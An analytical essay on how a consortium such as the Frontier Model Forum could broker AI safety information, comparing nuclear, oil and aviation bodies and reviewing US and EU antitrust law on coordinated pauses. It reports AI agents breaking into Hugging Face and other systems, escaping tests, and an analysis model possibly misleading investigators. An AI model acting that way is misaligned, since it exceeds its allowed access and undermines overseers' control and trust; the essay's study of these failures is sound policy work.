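The change in what companies promise is clearer. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the panel found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. An AI developer writes its own framework and can remove a promise that becomes burdensome, whereas chemical companies could neglect their association's codes but not rewrite them alone. Some revisions may reflect better knowledge of the risks, but Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders can't easily tell unless companies list and justify their changes.

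### Disclosure and conduct

None of these scores measures harm as directly as pounds of arsenic do. Wang and colleagues measured whether companies had published evidence that they kept their commitments, and Stelling and colleagues measured what companies had promised in writing. The Future of Life Institute's index includes a section on current harms but combines it with grades for governance and openness.

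A score based on disclosure can be too high or too low. A company that publishes an excellent security policy that its staff ignore will score better than one that protects its model weights well but says nothing about it.

The companies would probably reply that they never promised to publish most of this information. Only one of the eight White House commitments concerned public reporting. A detailed account of a company's defences could help thieves, and a company may not be free to reveal what it has told a government or a competitor in confidence. Developers could say of their frameworks that the methods are too new for rules as precise as an airline's, and that a rigid promise made too early might commit them to the wrong precaution.

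Much of this is fair, and Wang and colleagues accept that secrecy about security can be justified. But at least one company had publicly met each of their items on protecting weights, so the others could probably disclose more without helping thieves.

Good scores have not prevented serious failures to contain models, either. OpenAI led the White House ranking, and its agents later broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic led the two later rankings and found four cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems. These incidents do not necessarily mean that either company is less careful than its rivals.

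The scores also do not show whether the pledges changed anything. Wang and colleagues did not score the companies before they signed or compare them with companies that never did, so some of the conduct they credited may have predated the commitments. To find out, researchers would need figures that the law requires from every company, whether or not it has made a pledge, like those King and Lenox used from the Toxic Release Inventory. For AI, such a law could require each frontier developer to report how often its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems, how serious each case was, and how many test runs the developer had searched for such cases.

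## Can a broker be neutral when its members pay for it?

A body that collected such figures would know how often each developer had lost control of its models. It would need companies to trust it with this information and the public to believe what it reported. An industry consortium will find it hard to earn the trust of both, because the companies that confide in it may also pay its staff, choose its board and ask it to speak for them.

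Suppose a consortium's staff learn from confidential reports that four of its six members took weeks to notice that their agents had escaped from a test. A Senate committee then asks the consortium's director whether the law should require closer monitoring. If the director describes the reports, members will stop sending them, but a general answer will leave the committee thinking that monitoring works better than it does. A director who also lobbies for the members has an extra reason to give the general answer.

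A broker can treat its members even-handedly and still favour them over everyone else. OpenAI will share a jailbreak through a broker only if it expects the broker not to favour Google. A legislator is more likely to worry that the broker will favour OpenAI and Google over the public. Equal fees and votes help with OpenAI's worry but not with the legislator's, since six companies with equal votes may all prefer a weaker law.

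### Who pays for the FMF and who runs it

Members' dues made up all but $1,096 of the $2 million that the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) took in during the year to June 2024, according to its tax return, which the website Siviq reproduces. The FMF's *Annual Report* gives revenue of $3 million for the following year. If the six members paid equal shares of that, each paid $500,000. That is a negligible sum for Microsoft, but losing one member would cut the FMF's budget by a sixth.

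Members cannot use this threat very freely. The Frontier Model Forum required each company to commit to at least three years of financial support, according to its *Membership* page as of September 2024. It also spent only about half of its first year's revenue, leaving enough to run for nearly another year at the same rate.

The companies have more control over the board. Each voting member appoints one director, and four of the six directors named in the annual report worked in policy or public affairs. Google DeepMind appointed its head of frontier policy and public affairs, Anthropic its head of global affairs, OpenAI its head of national security policy, and Meta a director of AI policy and governance. Microsoft appointed its chief responsible AI officer, and Amazon a director from its cloud business. Policy staff usually deal with governments for their company, so they have more reason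 than a head of safety testing to think about how a finding might affect a bill.

The FMF has a conflict-of-interest policy, which directors sign every year, and some directors must disclose their personal financial interests and family ties. As described in the FMF's tax return, the policy doesn't address the larger conflict, which is that each director works for a company about which the FMF may learn something damaging. The return also lists four of the five voting directors at the time as independent. The tax authority's test of independence mainly concerns whether the organisation pays a director or does business with one, so a Google employee can pass it.

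An outside advisory board could have balanced the companies' influence. When the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) launched in 2023, it promised to set one up "over the coming months" to help guide its strategy and priorities. In September 2024, more than a year later, it was still promising a global advisory board that would include leaders from academia and civil society. The FMF's current account of its governance no longer mentions an advisory board, and its annual report names no advisers. The FMF does not appear to have announced that the board ever met, or to have explained why it dropped the promise. It consults outside experts on technical questions such as biosafety, but that gives them no say over its priorities.

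### Where advice ends and lobbying begins

American law lets a 501(c)(6) lobby without limit, so the FMF's rule against lobbying is its own choice. The FMF reported on its tax return that any lobbying it did in its first year cost no more than $2,000, which is consistent with the rule.

But the law's definition of lobbying is narrow. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, testifying before a congressional committee and answering an agency's published request for comments do not count as lobbying contacts. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) does both. Its website lists public comments as a regular type of publication, and its director, Meserole, testified in June. Google, which helps fund the FMF, had its own witness at the same hearing (Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*).

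Meserole told the subcommittee that he would not advocate or lobby for specific measures. He kept to this in much of his testimony, including his account of how models' hacking skills had grown. Other parts are hard to distinguish from advocacy. He advised against creating new channels for sharing information. He also argued that efforts to secure critical infrastructure would be ineffective without a parallel effort against adversarial distillation (the unauthorised copying of models), and he asked for clearer legal guidance on it. He had safety reasons, but less copying would also protect the members' sales, and new reporting channels would take some control away from them.

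A more useful test than the statute's is what the broker asks its audience to do. A broker that tells legislators how many models a jailbreak works on is giving them information. If it explains that a three-day reporting deadline would produce reports before anyone had found the cause, and also explains the drawbacks of a longer deadline, it is giving advice. If it urges them to choose the longer deadline, it is lobbying in the ordinary sense. By this test, some of Meserole's recommendations were lobbying, though they were mild and he made them in public.

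The FMF could set out the options and their drawbacks for Congress, and leave each member to recommend one in its own name. This would be more helpful than silence, which would leave Congress to hear about frontier AI mainly from the companies' own lobbyists. It would also reveal disagreements among the members that a joint recommendation hides. A broker could still influence a decision through its choice of facts, and no lobbying rule would prevent that.

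### Nuclear power's separate bodies

American nuclear operators pay for two organisations. INPO inspects and grades their plants but does not lobby. The Nuclear Energy Institute does the lobbying, representing the industry before Congress and the regulator.

The division does not make INPO independent of the industry, because the same utilities fund both bodies and their executives sit on both boards. But it does change the staff's work. An INPO inspector who finds a badly run control room has no colleague whose job is to assure Congress that control rooms are well run. INPO also has an advisory council drawn mostly from outside the industry, which is roughly what the FMF promised in 2023.

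The FMF resembles INPO in that its members have other ways to lobby, through their own staff and through trade associations. But INPO's directors are mostly senior executives of the companies that run the reactors, while most of the FMF's directors work on policy.

Separation also makes it hard for the public to judge whether INPO is lenient with its members. Outsiders cannot read INPO's evaluations and must rely on the regulator's own inspections.

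### The American Petroleum Institute does both jobs

The American Petroleum Institute (API) has developed technical standards for the oil industry since 1924, and it is also the industry's main lobbyist in Washington. In 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and caused the largest marine oil spill in American history. The national commission that investigated the disaster found that API's reliability as a standard-setter was "compromised by its role as the industry's principal lobbyist" (quoted in ThinkProgress' *Spill Commission*). Safer practice can cost money, and the commission found that API regularly resisted rules that regulators believed would make drilling safer.

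The commission's main example began with guidance on managing offshore safety, which API published in May 1993. The first edition omitted a key element of standard safety management and did not cover drilling rigs, according to Oil Change International's *API is compromised says Deepwater report*. Safety+Health's *Government, industry unprepared for risks* reports that API fought for years against compulsory safety-management systems like those in other countries. The US government announced a mandatory system only after the spill, almost two decades after Britain adopted the approach.

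API also opposed changes to the incident-reporting rule that would have helped to identify risks. This is the most serious charge against it as a broker, because engineers who write safety standards need to know what has gone wrong, while a lobbyist may prefer that nobody collect that information.

API replied that the commission was judging a whole industry by one accident (Van Ryan, 2011, *Presidential Commission Fails to Recognize Safety Improvements*). That may be a fair objection to the commission's wider conclusions about oil companies, but it does not answer the criticism of API, which rested on a record of nearly 20 years.

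The commission wanted any new safety body to be independent of the American Petroleum Institute (API), but the industry wanted it inside API. Oil Change International's *Compromised API set for key safety role* reported at the time that companies were going ahead with their plan despite the findings. The industry formed the resulting body, the Center for Offshore Safety, in 2011, according to API's *After Macondo* (2020). The center has its own governing board, drawn from oil companies and their contractors, and publishes pooled figures on members' safety performance. This separates the safety staff somewhat from the lobbyists, though both still work for the same parent organisation.

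The arrangement has lasted. Delimatsis, Bijlmakers and Borowicz, who studied how API adapted to the criticism, report that the federal offshore regulator endorsed its response. In 2019 the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, still objected that federal drilling rules would adopt standards that a lobbying group had written and copyrighted, and it later submitted this criticism to the government. API lets anyone read, free of charge, the standards that government rules cite. Readers can therefore see what a standard requires, but not whether its writers left out a stricter requirement because it would not have worked or because it would have been expensive.

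In 2013 the offshore regulator went outside the industry and arranged for the Bureau of Transportation Statistics, a federal agency with no power over oil companies, to collect confidential reports of near misses.

### NASA and MITRE hold aviation's reports

Aviation had adopted this solution decades earlier. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too soon and hit a ridge in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident about six weeks before. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed to pass the warning to TWA's.

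The FAA set up a confidential reporting scheme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to use it, because they would be admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA asked NASA, which cannot punish pilots, to run the scheme, and NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in 1976. NASA's analysts read each report, call the sender with any questions, and remove identifying details before adding it to a public database. The FAA generally waives the penalty for someone who breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

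The FAA pays for the scheme, so NASA depends on money from the agency that pilots feared. The scheme works because the FAA does not learn who sent a report, and pilots care more about that than about who funds NASA.

Airlines also fear that a competitor could use their flight recorder data in its marketing, since the data reveal, for example, how often their crews approach a runway too fast. Since 2007, MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government, has held such data for a programme called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing. The FAA also pays for this programme, and a board of government and industry representatives oversees it. An airline can compare itself with the industry but cannot look up a named rival. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team uses the combined results to find new risks and to check whether its measures are working.

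Because of this protection, the regulator may miss a problem at a particular airline. In 2013 the Transportation Department's inspector general criticised FAA inspectors' limited access to the programme's data.

AI companies could copy the arrangement, but anonymity would protect them less, because a description of the test environment could be enough to identify one of six developers, while NASA's reports could come from any of hundreds of thousands of pilots. CAISI, the government centre that tests AI models, has the expertise to host the arrangement, but if Congress gave the centre the power to block a release, developers would have the same reason to avoid it that pilots had to avoid the FAA.

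### METR's investigation inside OpenAI

An outside investigator has no members, so it avoids the problem of member funding. METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents, has done pilot risk assessments with five of the FMF's six members, all except Microsoft. It therefore holds confidential information from several competing developers, much as a consortium does.

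Donations pay for nearly all of METR's work. It has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier developers, though it uses large amounts of free access to these companies' models. Barnes wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR used to be open to donations from these employees if they made up less than half of its funding and none came from senior decision-makers. METR has not run short without this money. In August 2026, it reported that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, more than 20 times the FMF's latest annual revenue.

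METR sorts the information companies give it into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a code name, according to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026). Holding confidential information also makes a broker a target for attackers. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to publicly available models and, in a separate incident, had probed its systems. It believes they accessed no sensitive information.

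METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack is the best-documented test of this design. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of the inquiry in unusual detail. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt joined them on contract from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI between late July and mid-August. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit, but invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

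The inquiry did a broker's job by giving every other developer a detailed account of one developer's failure. But OpenAI controlled much of what the account could cover. It set the period under review, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The agreement limited the investigators to seven questions about the agents' behaviour. Greenblatt (2026) lists what they could not examine, including how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether its planned repairs were adequate. A competitor trying to prevent the same accident would probably want to know those things most.

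OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the inquiry's scope and terms. The investigators' private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased others. They were able to state at the top of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. This is a useful safeguard because a company could not hide something important without readers knowing that it had.

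METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's computing services. The three investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. They found that the model often accepted the attacking agents' view of events too readily, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

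No funding rule removes METR's need for good relations with developers. The investigators knew that a report that embarrassed OpenAI might discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators in. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that this concern affected some of their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions.

Readers on the forum LessWrong were divided over *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. One argued that no other industry would have called the report independent, because METR's access to future incidents depends on OpenAI's goodwill. This reader wanted a body like the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates every American airline crash and can demand evidence and publish its findings without the airline's permission. Another reader pointed out that OpenAI had twice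 let the investigators return for more data.

Both have a point, but OpenAI's terms were much better than the terms METR once had. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to tell outsiders what it had found. In 2026 METR published 91 pages. OpenAI released its own 37-page account the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators had not seen that account in advance, and checking its claims was outside their remit.

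### The safeguards that recur

| Body | Who pays | Who appoints | Who sees data that identify a company or person | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Members | Each member appoints one director | Members; staff access not made public | Guidance and general statements about the exchange |
| INPO | Mostly members | Members choose the board | INPO's inspectors and the plant; chief executives hear every grade | Very little about individual plants |
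| API's Center for Offshore Safety | Industry | Industry | The centre's staff | Guidance and pooled safety figures |
| NASA's reporting system | FAA | NASA | NASA's analysts | Reports without names, alerts and studies |
| MITRE's airline data programme | FAA | Government and industry share the board | MITRE's analysts; each airline sees its own data | Combined results |
| METR's inquiry at OpenAI | Donors, plus free computing from OpenAI | METR, at OpenAI's invitation | The investigators | A report naming OpenAI, after OpenAI's redactions |

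All these bodies depend on an interested party for money or access, so member funding alone cannot disqualify a broker. The more successful designs limit how the payer can use its position. NASA and MITRE keep names from the agency that funds them. INPO, NASA and MITRE also work under agreed limits on how anyone may use the information, as does the FMF.

INPO, NASA, MITRE and METR also leave lobbying for the industry to others. API lobbied for its industry itself, and it is the only one of these bodies whose neutrality an official inquiry has rejected. One case cannot prove that lobbying undermines a broker's neutrality, but the inquiry's reasoning would apply to any consortium that collected incident reports while campaigning against a law on incident reporting.

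Brokers differ most in their right to publish, which largely determines whether outsiders have reason to trust them. NASA needs no airline's consent to issue a warning. METR needed OpenAI's consent to publish non-public details but could reveal the terms it had accepted. The FMF's members control its board, and outsiders see only general statements about what the members share. This arrangement may be enough for OpenAI and Google to trust the FMF with information about a jailbreak, but it gives a legislator very little reason to believe that the FMF would report a failure common to all six members.

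The FMF could improve on this without giving up its members' money. It could add directors from outside the industry, ask members to send their heads of safety instead of their policy staff, and let an independent reviewer inspect the exchange and publish a verdict that the board could not edit. Its members could also agree now to admit an outside investigator after any serious incident, and list in advance what the company may redact. The investigator could then write a critical report without worrying about losing the next invitation.

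## What competition law allows

Even a broker trusted by its members and the public could lead those members to break the law. If the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) told Google that OpenAI would hold back a dangerous model provided Google did the same, it would be helping two competitors agree on when to sell their products. Competition law exists largely to prevent such agreements, and good motives do little to excuse them.

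### How US courts judge an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Taken literally, this would outlaw many ordinary contracts, so the Supreme Court applies it only to unreasonable restraints. Section 1 also covers only agreements, so it would not apply if Anthropic decided on its own to delay a model because of worrying test results.

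Some agreements between competitors are illegal per se, meaning that a court condemns them without asking why the companies made them. Agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output are usually illegal per se because they nearly always harm buyers. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, asking how much the agreement harms competition, what it does to improve competition, and whether the companies could have achieved the same improvement with less harm. Defendants win most of these cases, though a large case can take years.

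Safety arguments are hard to make under this test. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society had forbidden its members to discuss prices with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. It argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected the defence as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition benefits buyers, and a court could not decide otherwise for one profession.

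Safety can still matter under the ruling, because a standard that helps customers tell a safe product from an unsafe one can improve competition, and a court may count that in the standard's favour. But developers will struggle to defend an agreement on the grounds that competition itself makes AI dangerous, which is the main argument for a coordinated slowdown. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, thinks a court might be more lenient with AI because the harm could be catastrophic and would fall largely on people who had not bought the product. But he doubts that a company's lawyers would want to spend years finding out whether a court would agree.

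Losing an antitrust case would be expensive. The Justice Department can prosecute per se violations as crimes, and private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses. In a hypothetical case where an illegal six-month delay made 20 million subscribers overpay by $2 a month, they would lose $240 million and be owed $720 million in damages. They could collect the full amount from any one of the companies involved. State attorneys general can also sue, regardless of the federal administration's view of the agreement.

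### From a shared jailbreak to a shared delay

Sharing jailbreaks carries less antitrust risk than any other activity that AI consortia have tried or proposed. The prompts contain no information about prices or output, and fixing the flaw improves the product, so a court would almost certainly apply the rule of reason and find little to object to. In 1925 the Supreme Court allowed makers of maple flooring to exchange average costs and past sales figures through their association, and those figures bear much more directly on pricing than a jailbreak does. Two companies that agree to switch off a feature until both have fixed it run a greater risk, because they are then limiting what they sell as well as exchanging information.

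The rule of reason also applies when companies test each other's models. Testing carries little antitrust risk when the models are already on sale, since any customer could run similar tests. A company that tests a rival's unreleased model learns how good the rival's next product will be and roughly when to expect it, and could delay or hurry its own launch in response. Felstead (2026) suggests in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that fear of regulators may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only public models in 2025. Ordinary commercial secrecy would explain it equally well. The risk would rise sharply if each company promised not to release a model that failed the other's tests.

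The antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp (2026) thinks the long history of court cases on common standards mostly favours the companies. *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity* traces the Supreme Court's approval of private standard-setting to the maple flooring case. The court became very suspicious of private safety standards in the 1960s, but judges now apply the rule of reason to any standard that is not a cover for a cartel. Hovenkamp's leading example is *Eliason*, in which a maker of commercial refrigerators challenged the National Sanitation Foundation for refusing to approve its design. The manufacturer lost, and the court held that a challenger must show that the body discriminated against it or that the conduct as a whole was plainly anticompetitive and unreasonable.

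Two later cases show what discrimination can look like:

- In *Allied Tube* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of the National Fire Protection Association with new members, who voted against allowing plastic conduit in its building code. They won by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court held that they could be liable under antitrust law.
- In *Hydrolevel* (1982), people connected with a competitor used their positions at the American Society of Mechanical Engineers to get a letter suggesting that a rival's boiler safety device was unsafe. The Supreme Court held the society itself liable.

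Open models might be the AI equivalent of plastic conduit. If developers of closed models dominated a standards body and it disqualified open models without a good technical reason, both the developers and the body could be sued. Outside directors, published reasons and a right of appeal would reduce this risk and help ease doubts about the body's neutrality when its members fund it.

Agreeing to delay a release is by far the riskiest activity, because a court could see it as a simple limit on output and condemn it per se. Felstead applies the law to coordinated pausing, a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and notifies other developers, which stop work on similar models. They investigate the danger, reduce it and resume once they meet agreed safety thresholds.

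The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit. If each company decides for itself to pause under public pressure, there is no agreement. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the scheme is easier to defend, but one company's failed test still stops another's work. A formal pact between the developers carries the most risk. Felstead points out that commitments, notification, verification and penalties for defectors would make a pause work, but would also prove in court that an agreement existed.

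OpenAI's charter raises a similar problem. In it, the company promises that if a safety-conscious rival is close to building artificial general intelligence, OpenAI will stop competing with that rival and start assisting it. The company would settle the details in "case-by-case agreements". OpenAI could decide on its own to stop competing, but Felstead thinks an agreement with the rival to stop and assist could count as an illegal limit on output. He adds that the charter's conditions are so vague that OpenAI may never have to act on the promise.

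Hovenkamp has a more basic objection to a private pause. Companies would choose the level of innovation that maximised their profits, which would almost certainly be lower than the level that was best for everyone. He cites as precedent a 1969 case in which the Justice Department accused American carmakers of using a joint research programme on pollution controls to delay fitting them. The carmakers settled without a trial, so no court established the facts, but the accusation shows how cooperation in the name of safety can delay safety improvements.

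He sees more promise in a delay that follows from a standard. Members of a standards body may agree not to deploy a product that the body has identified as unsafe. This can keep a model off the market for as long as a pause would, but the reason is a defect in that model. A developer that fixes the defect can release its model while others are still fixing theirs, which an agreement to release nothing before a set date would not allow.

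Government involvement can remove the antitrust risk, but only in certain forms. Felstead notes that if Congress required developers to stop at a given level of danger, obeying the law would not be a conspiracy. Companies may also lobby together for such a law, even one that would hurt their competitors, because the courts protect petitions to the government. Encouragement from officials is not enough. The Supreme Court held in 1940 that oil companies were not immune just because officials had known of their price-fixing and tacitly approved it. The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to settle standards among themselves, and six companies later signed its accord, but neither the instruction nor the accord exempts the companies from the Sherman Act.

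### What a broker should filter out

A safety report often contains commercial information that the recipients do not need. Suppose a developer writes that its new model, due in March at $30 a month, will help with a dangerous virus if the user splits the request into small steps. The other developers need to know about the splitting. They don't need the price or the month. A broker can separate the two before any competitor sees the report:

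| In the member's report | What the broker should do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that defeat a safeguard, and the fix | Pass them on quickly | Recipients can protect their own models |
| The sender's name | Remove it where possible | It shows which product is in trouble |
| Prices, costs and customers | Delete them | Rivals could use them to coordinate prices |
| Features of an unreleased model | Keep only the danger and how to test for it | The rest is a product plan |
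| A planned release date | Delete it | Rivals could time their launches around it |
| A proposal that everyone should wait | Refuse to carry it | It invites an agreement to limit output |

The broker's staff can apply the same rules to meetings by setting the agenda in advance, keeping minutes and having a lawyer stop any discussion that strays. The filter works only if no one who sees the raw reports works for a member.

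Federal agencies once published a rule of thumb for exchanging price and cost data in health care, and other industries also followed it. A third party had to collect the figures, they had to be more than three months old, and each published number had to combine data from at least five contributors, none supplying more than 25% of it. The agencies withdrew the rule in 2023. The FMF, with six members, could barely have met the five-contributor minimum. A jailbreak warning would be useless after three months, so a safety broker has to rely on removing sensitive subjects rather than on delay.

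Using a broker does not by itself make an exchange lawful. In 2023, the Justice Department sued Agri Stats, a company that collects figures from meat processors and sells them detailed reports, alleging that the reports helped the processors limit competition. A broker can also become the hub of a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, in which competitors never speak to each other but all make the same promise to someone in the middle. The FMF's imagined message from OpenAI to Google would be a step toward such a conspiracy.

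### Existing protections and their gaps

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers the most dependable protection. It requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason. Companies that notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) of their venture also face single instead of triple damages if they lose an antitrust suit. Felstead thinks well-drafted safety collaborations could qualify, since the act covers experiments, testing prototypes and exchanging research information. This would suit cross-testing. But the act excludes agreements that restrict output, so it would not protect a pause.

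Congress extended the act to standards bodies in 2004. To qualify, a body must follow open and balanced procedures, with due process and a right of appeal, and a group run by three leading developers might find it hard to show that it does. The extension protects the organisation but not the companies that take part in it. SAFA, the standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning, could therefore qualify for single damages while its founders remained liable for triple damages. The act has no expiry date, and both protections remained available in December 2026.

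A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it intends to challenge a particular plan. In 2014, for example, it told the security firm CyberPoint that it did not intend to challenge TruSTAR, a platform on which companies would anonymously share details of cyberattacks. The FMF could ask for the same assurance about its own exchange. It would have to describe the exchange in detail, and the department normally publishes the request along with its answer. That may put members off, but it would also give outsiders some of the information about the exchange that the FMF has so far withheld. The procedure was still open in late 2026, but the department does not appear to have published a letter on safety cooperation among frontier developers.

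The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 goes further and exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats or defences for a cybersecurity purpose. How far it covers AI is uncertain, because the act concerns attacks on the confidentiality, integrity or availability of computer systems. A jailbreak that makes a model reveal another customer's data fits that description, but one that makes it explain how to produce a nerve agent fits poorly because the developer's system keeps running normally. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that the act already covers relevant research but would prefer Congress to say so explicitly.

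The 2015 act is also less secure than the research act because it has an expiry date. It lapsed at the end of September 2025, and Congress revived it that November with a short extension. Any consortium that wants to rely on it in December 2026 would need to check that it is still in force.

In December 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which had reassured companies by describing "safety zones" for ventures unlikely to do harm. The two agencies have since opened a joint inquiry into new guidance, and Felstead reports that several submissions asked them to protect collaboration on safety among AI developers. Restoring the old guidelines would do little for the FMF, because the safety zone for research normally required at least three comparable independent research efforts outside the venture. The FMF includes most of the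 leading American developers, so few such efforts remain outside it.

### How the EU's rules compare

The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors explain Article 101 of the EU treaty, which bans agreements that restrict competition but allows those that meet four conditions: they bring real benefits, consumers receive a fair share, the restriction is necessary, and enough competition remains. In principle, companies can use this defence for any agreement, but the most serious restrictions rarely meet the conditions. In the United States, companies have no such defence for a per se offence.

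For the less risky activities, the two systems reach similar results. The EU guidelines treat exchanging future prices or output plans as one of the worst offences, and recommend trustees or separate "clean teams" to handle sensitive data. They treat standards favourably if anyone can help write them and nobody has to adopt them. A separate EU regulation, which Felstead quotes, describes joint research as most useful when the partners contribute complementary skills. It automatically exempts competitors only if their combined market share is 25% or less, a limit the leading AI developers could easily exceed together.

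The guidelines also have a sustainability chapter that sometimes lets companies count benefits to people who don't buy the product. A joint promise to stop using a polluting material might qualify. Preventing an AI catastrophe looks like a similar benefit, but the chapter was not written for AI safety, and developers cannot be sure it would permit a joint delay. European victims generally claim their actual losses rather than three times that amount, though the Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

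### The campaign for an exemption

In April 2026 Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said he wanted America to be "a giant in the AI space" but did not want companies to break the rules on sharing information and collaborating (Semafor, *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026). By summer, members of Congress from both parties were trying to change those rules.

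On 23 July, Republican Senator Jim Banks and Democratic Senator Adam Schiff introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate. House members introduced a companion bill the same day, and AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) lists five Republican and four Democratic co-sponsors. The Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026) presented the bill as a defence against Chinese espionage and the copying of American models.

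Its text is much broader. It would exempt companies that share information about serious AI risks, including weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, loss of human control and AI that dangerously improves itself. It would also exempt agreements to reduce those risks by delaying or limiting the development, training, testing or release of AI.

Suppose three developers discover that their next models could all help to design a virus, and they want to hold them back for three months. Under the bill, they would first have to send the head of the antitrust division a written notice describing the risk and the planned delay, but they would not have to wait for approval. If a customer later sued, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that no more than an insubstantial part of the delay served any other purpose. They could lose that defence if an internal email showed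 that someone had welcomed the delay as a chance to shrink a rival's lead.

The burden of proof is a serious safeguard, but other parts of the bill are looser. The bill sets no maximum length for a delay. The government would have to keep the notice secret, so the public might never learn that the developers had agreed to a delay. The clause that rules out price-fixing, market division and boycotts refers only to sharing information, not to agreements on delay, although the requirement of an exclusive safety purpose should rule out most such abuses.

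Representative Bob Latta had offered a very similar exemption in June, apparently as an addition to the House's defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) differs from the Senate bill mainly in how it treats delays and in the power it gives the agencies:

| | Banks–Schiff bill | Latta amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Protected conduct on delays | Coordinating and making agreements | Exchanging information and assistance to coordinate strategies |
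| Prior notice goes to | Justice Department | Justice Department and FTC |
| How the government can stop it | Seek an injunction if the companies cannot prove their defence, or show that the plan would probably increase the overall risk | Seek an injunction after deciding that the companies are acting in bad faith or unreasonably harming competition |

Senators also sought an exemption. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that they had secured a narrow one in the annual defence legislation earlier in the year, but no exemption appears to have become law by early December.

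The politics of an antitrust exemption changed after Amodei's September essay, which called for government permission to coordinate a slower pace. Until then, supporters could present an exemption as a defense against foreign spies. Three days after the essay, FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. In his view, the regulations would keep out challengers while the exemption let established companies cooperate. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reports that Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

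Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies continued their efforts by approaching both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The administration called this "moat-digging", business slang for building barriers against competitors. The objection has some force against a broad exemption, which the leading developers could use to protect their position. It is much weaker against an exemption for sharing jailbreaks, which would help a smaller developer at least as much as a large one if the smaller developer were admitted to the exchange.

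### The September lawsuit

In September, while the companies were asking for permission to coordinate, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in *Buist v. Anthropic*, accusing them of having already done so. According to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, the plaintiffs are AI users in Florida and California who allege that the companies publicly agreed to slow development together. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes the alleged victims as paying subscribers.

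The complaint draws on the companies' public statements (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). Amodei wrote that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs can present Amodei's remark as an admission that he knew the plan was illegal, while Anthropic can reply that a company still asking for permission has not yet made the agreement. Altman's remark is more damaging than Amodei's if he meant that OpenAI would coordinate without a waiver, but harmless if he meant that it would slow down alone.

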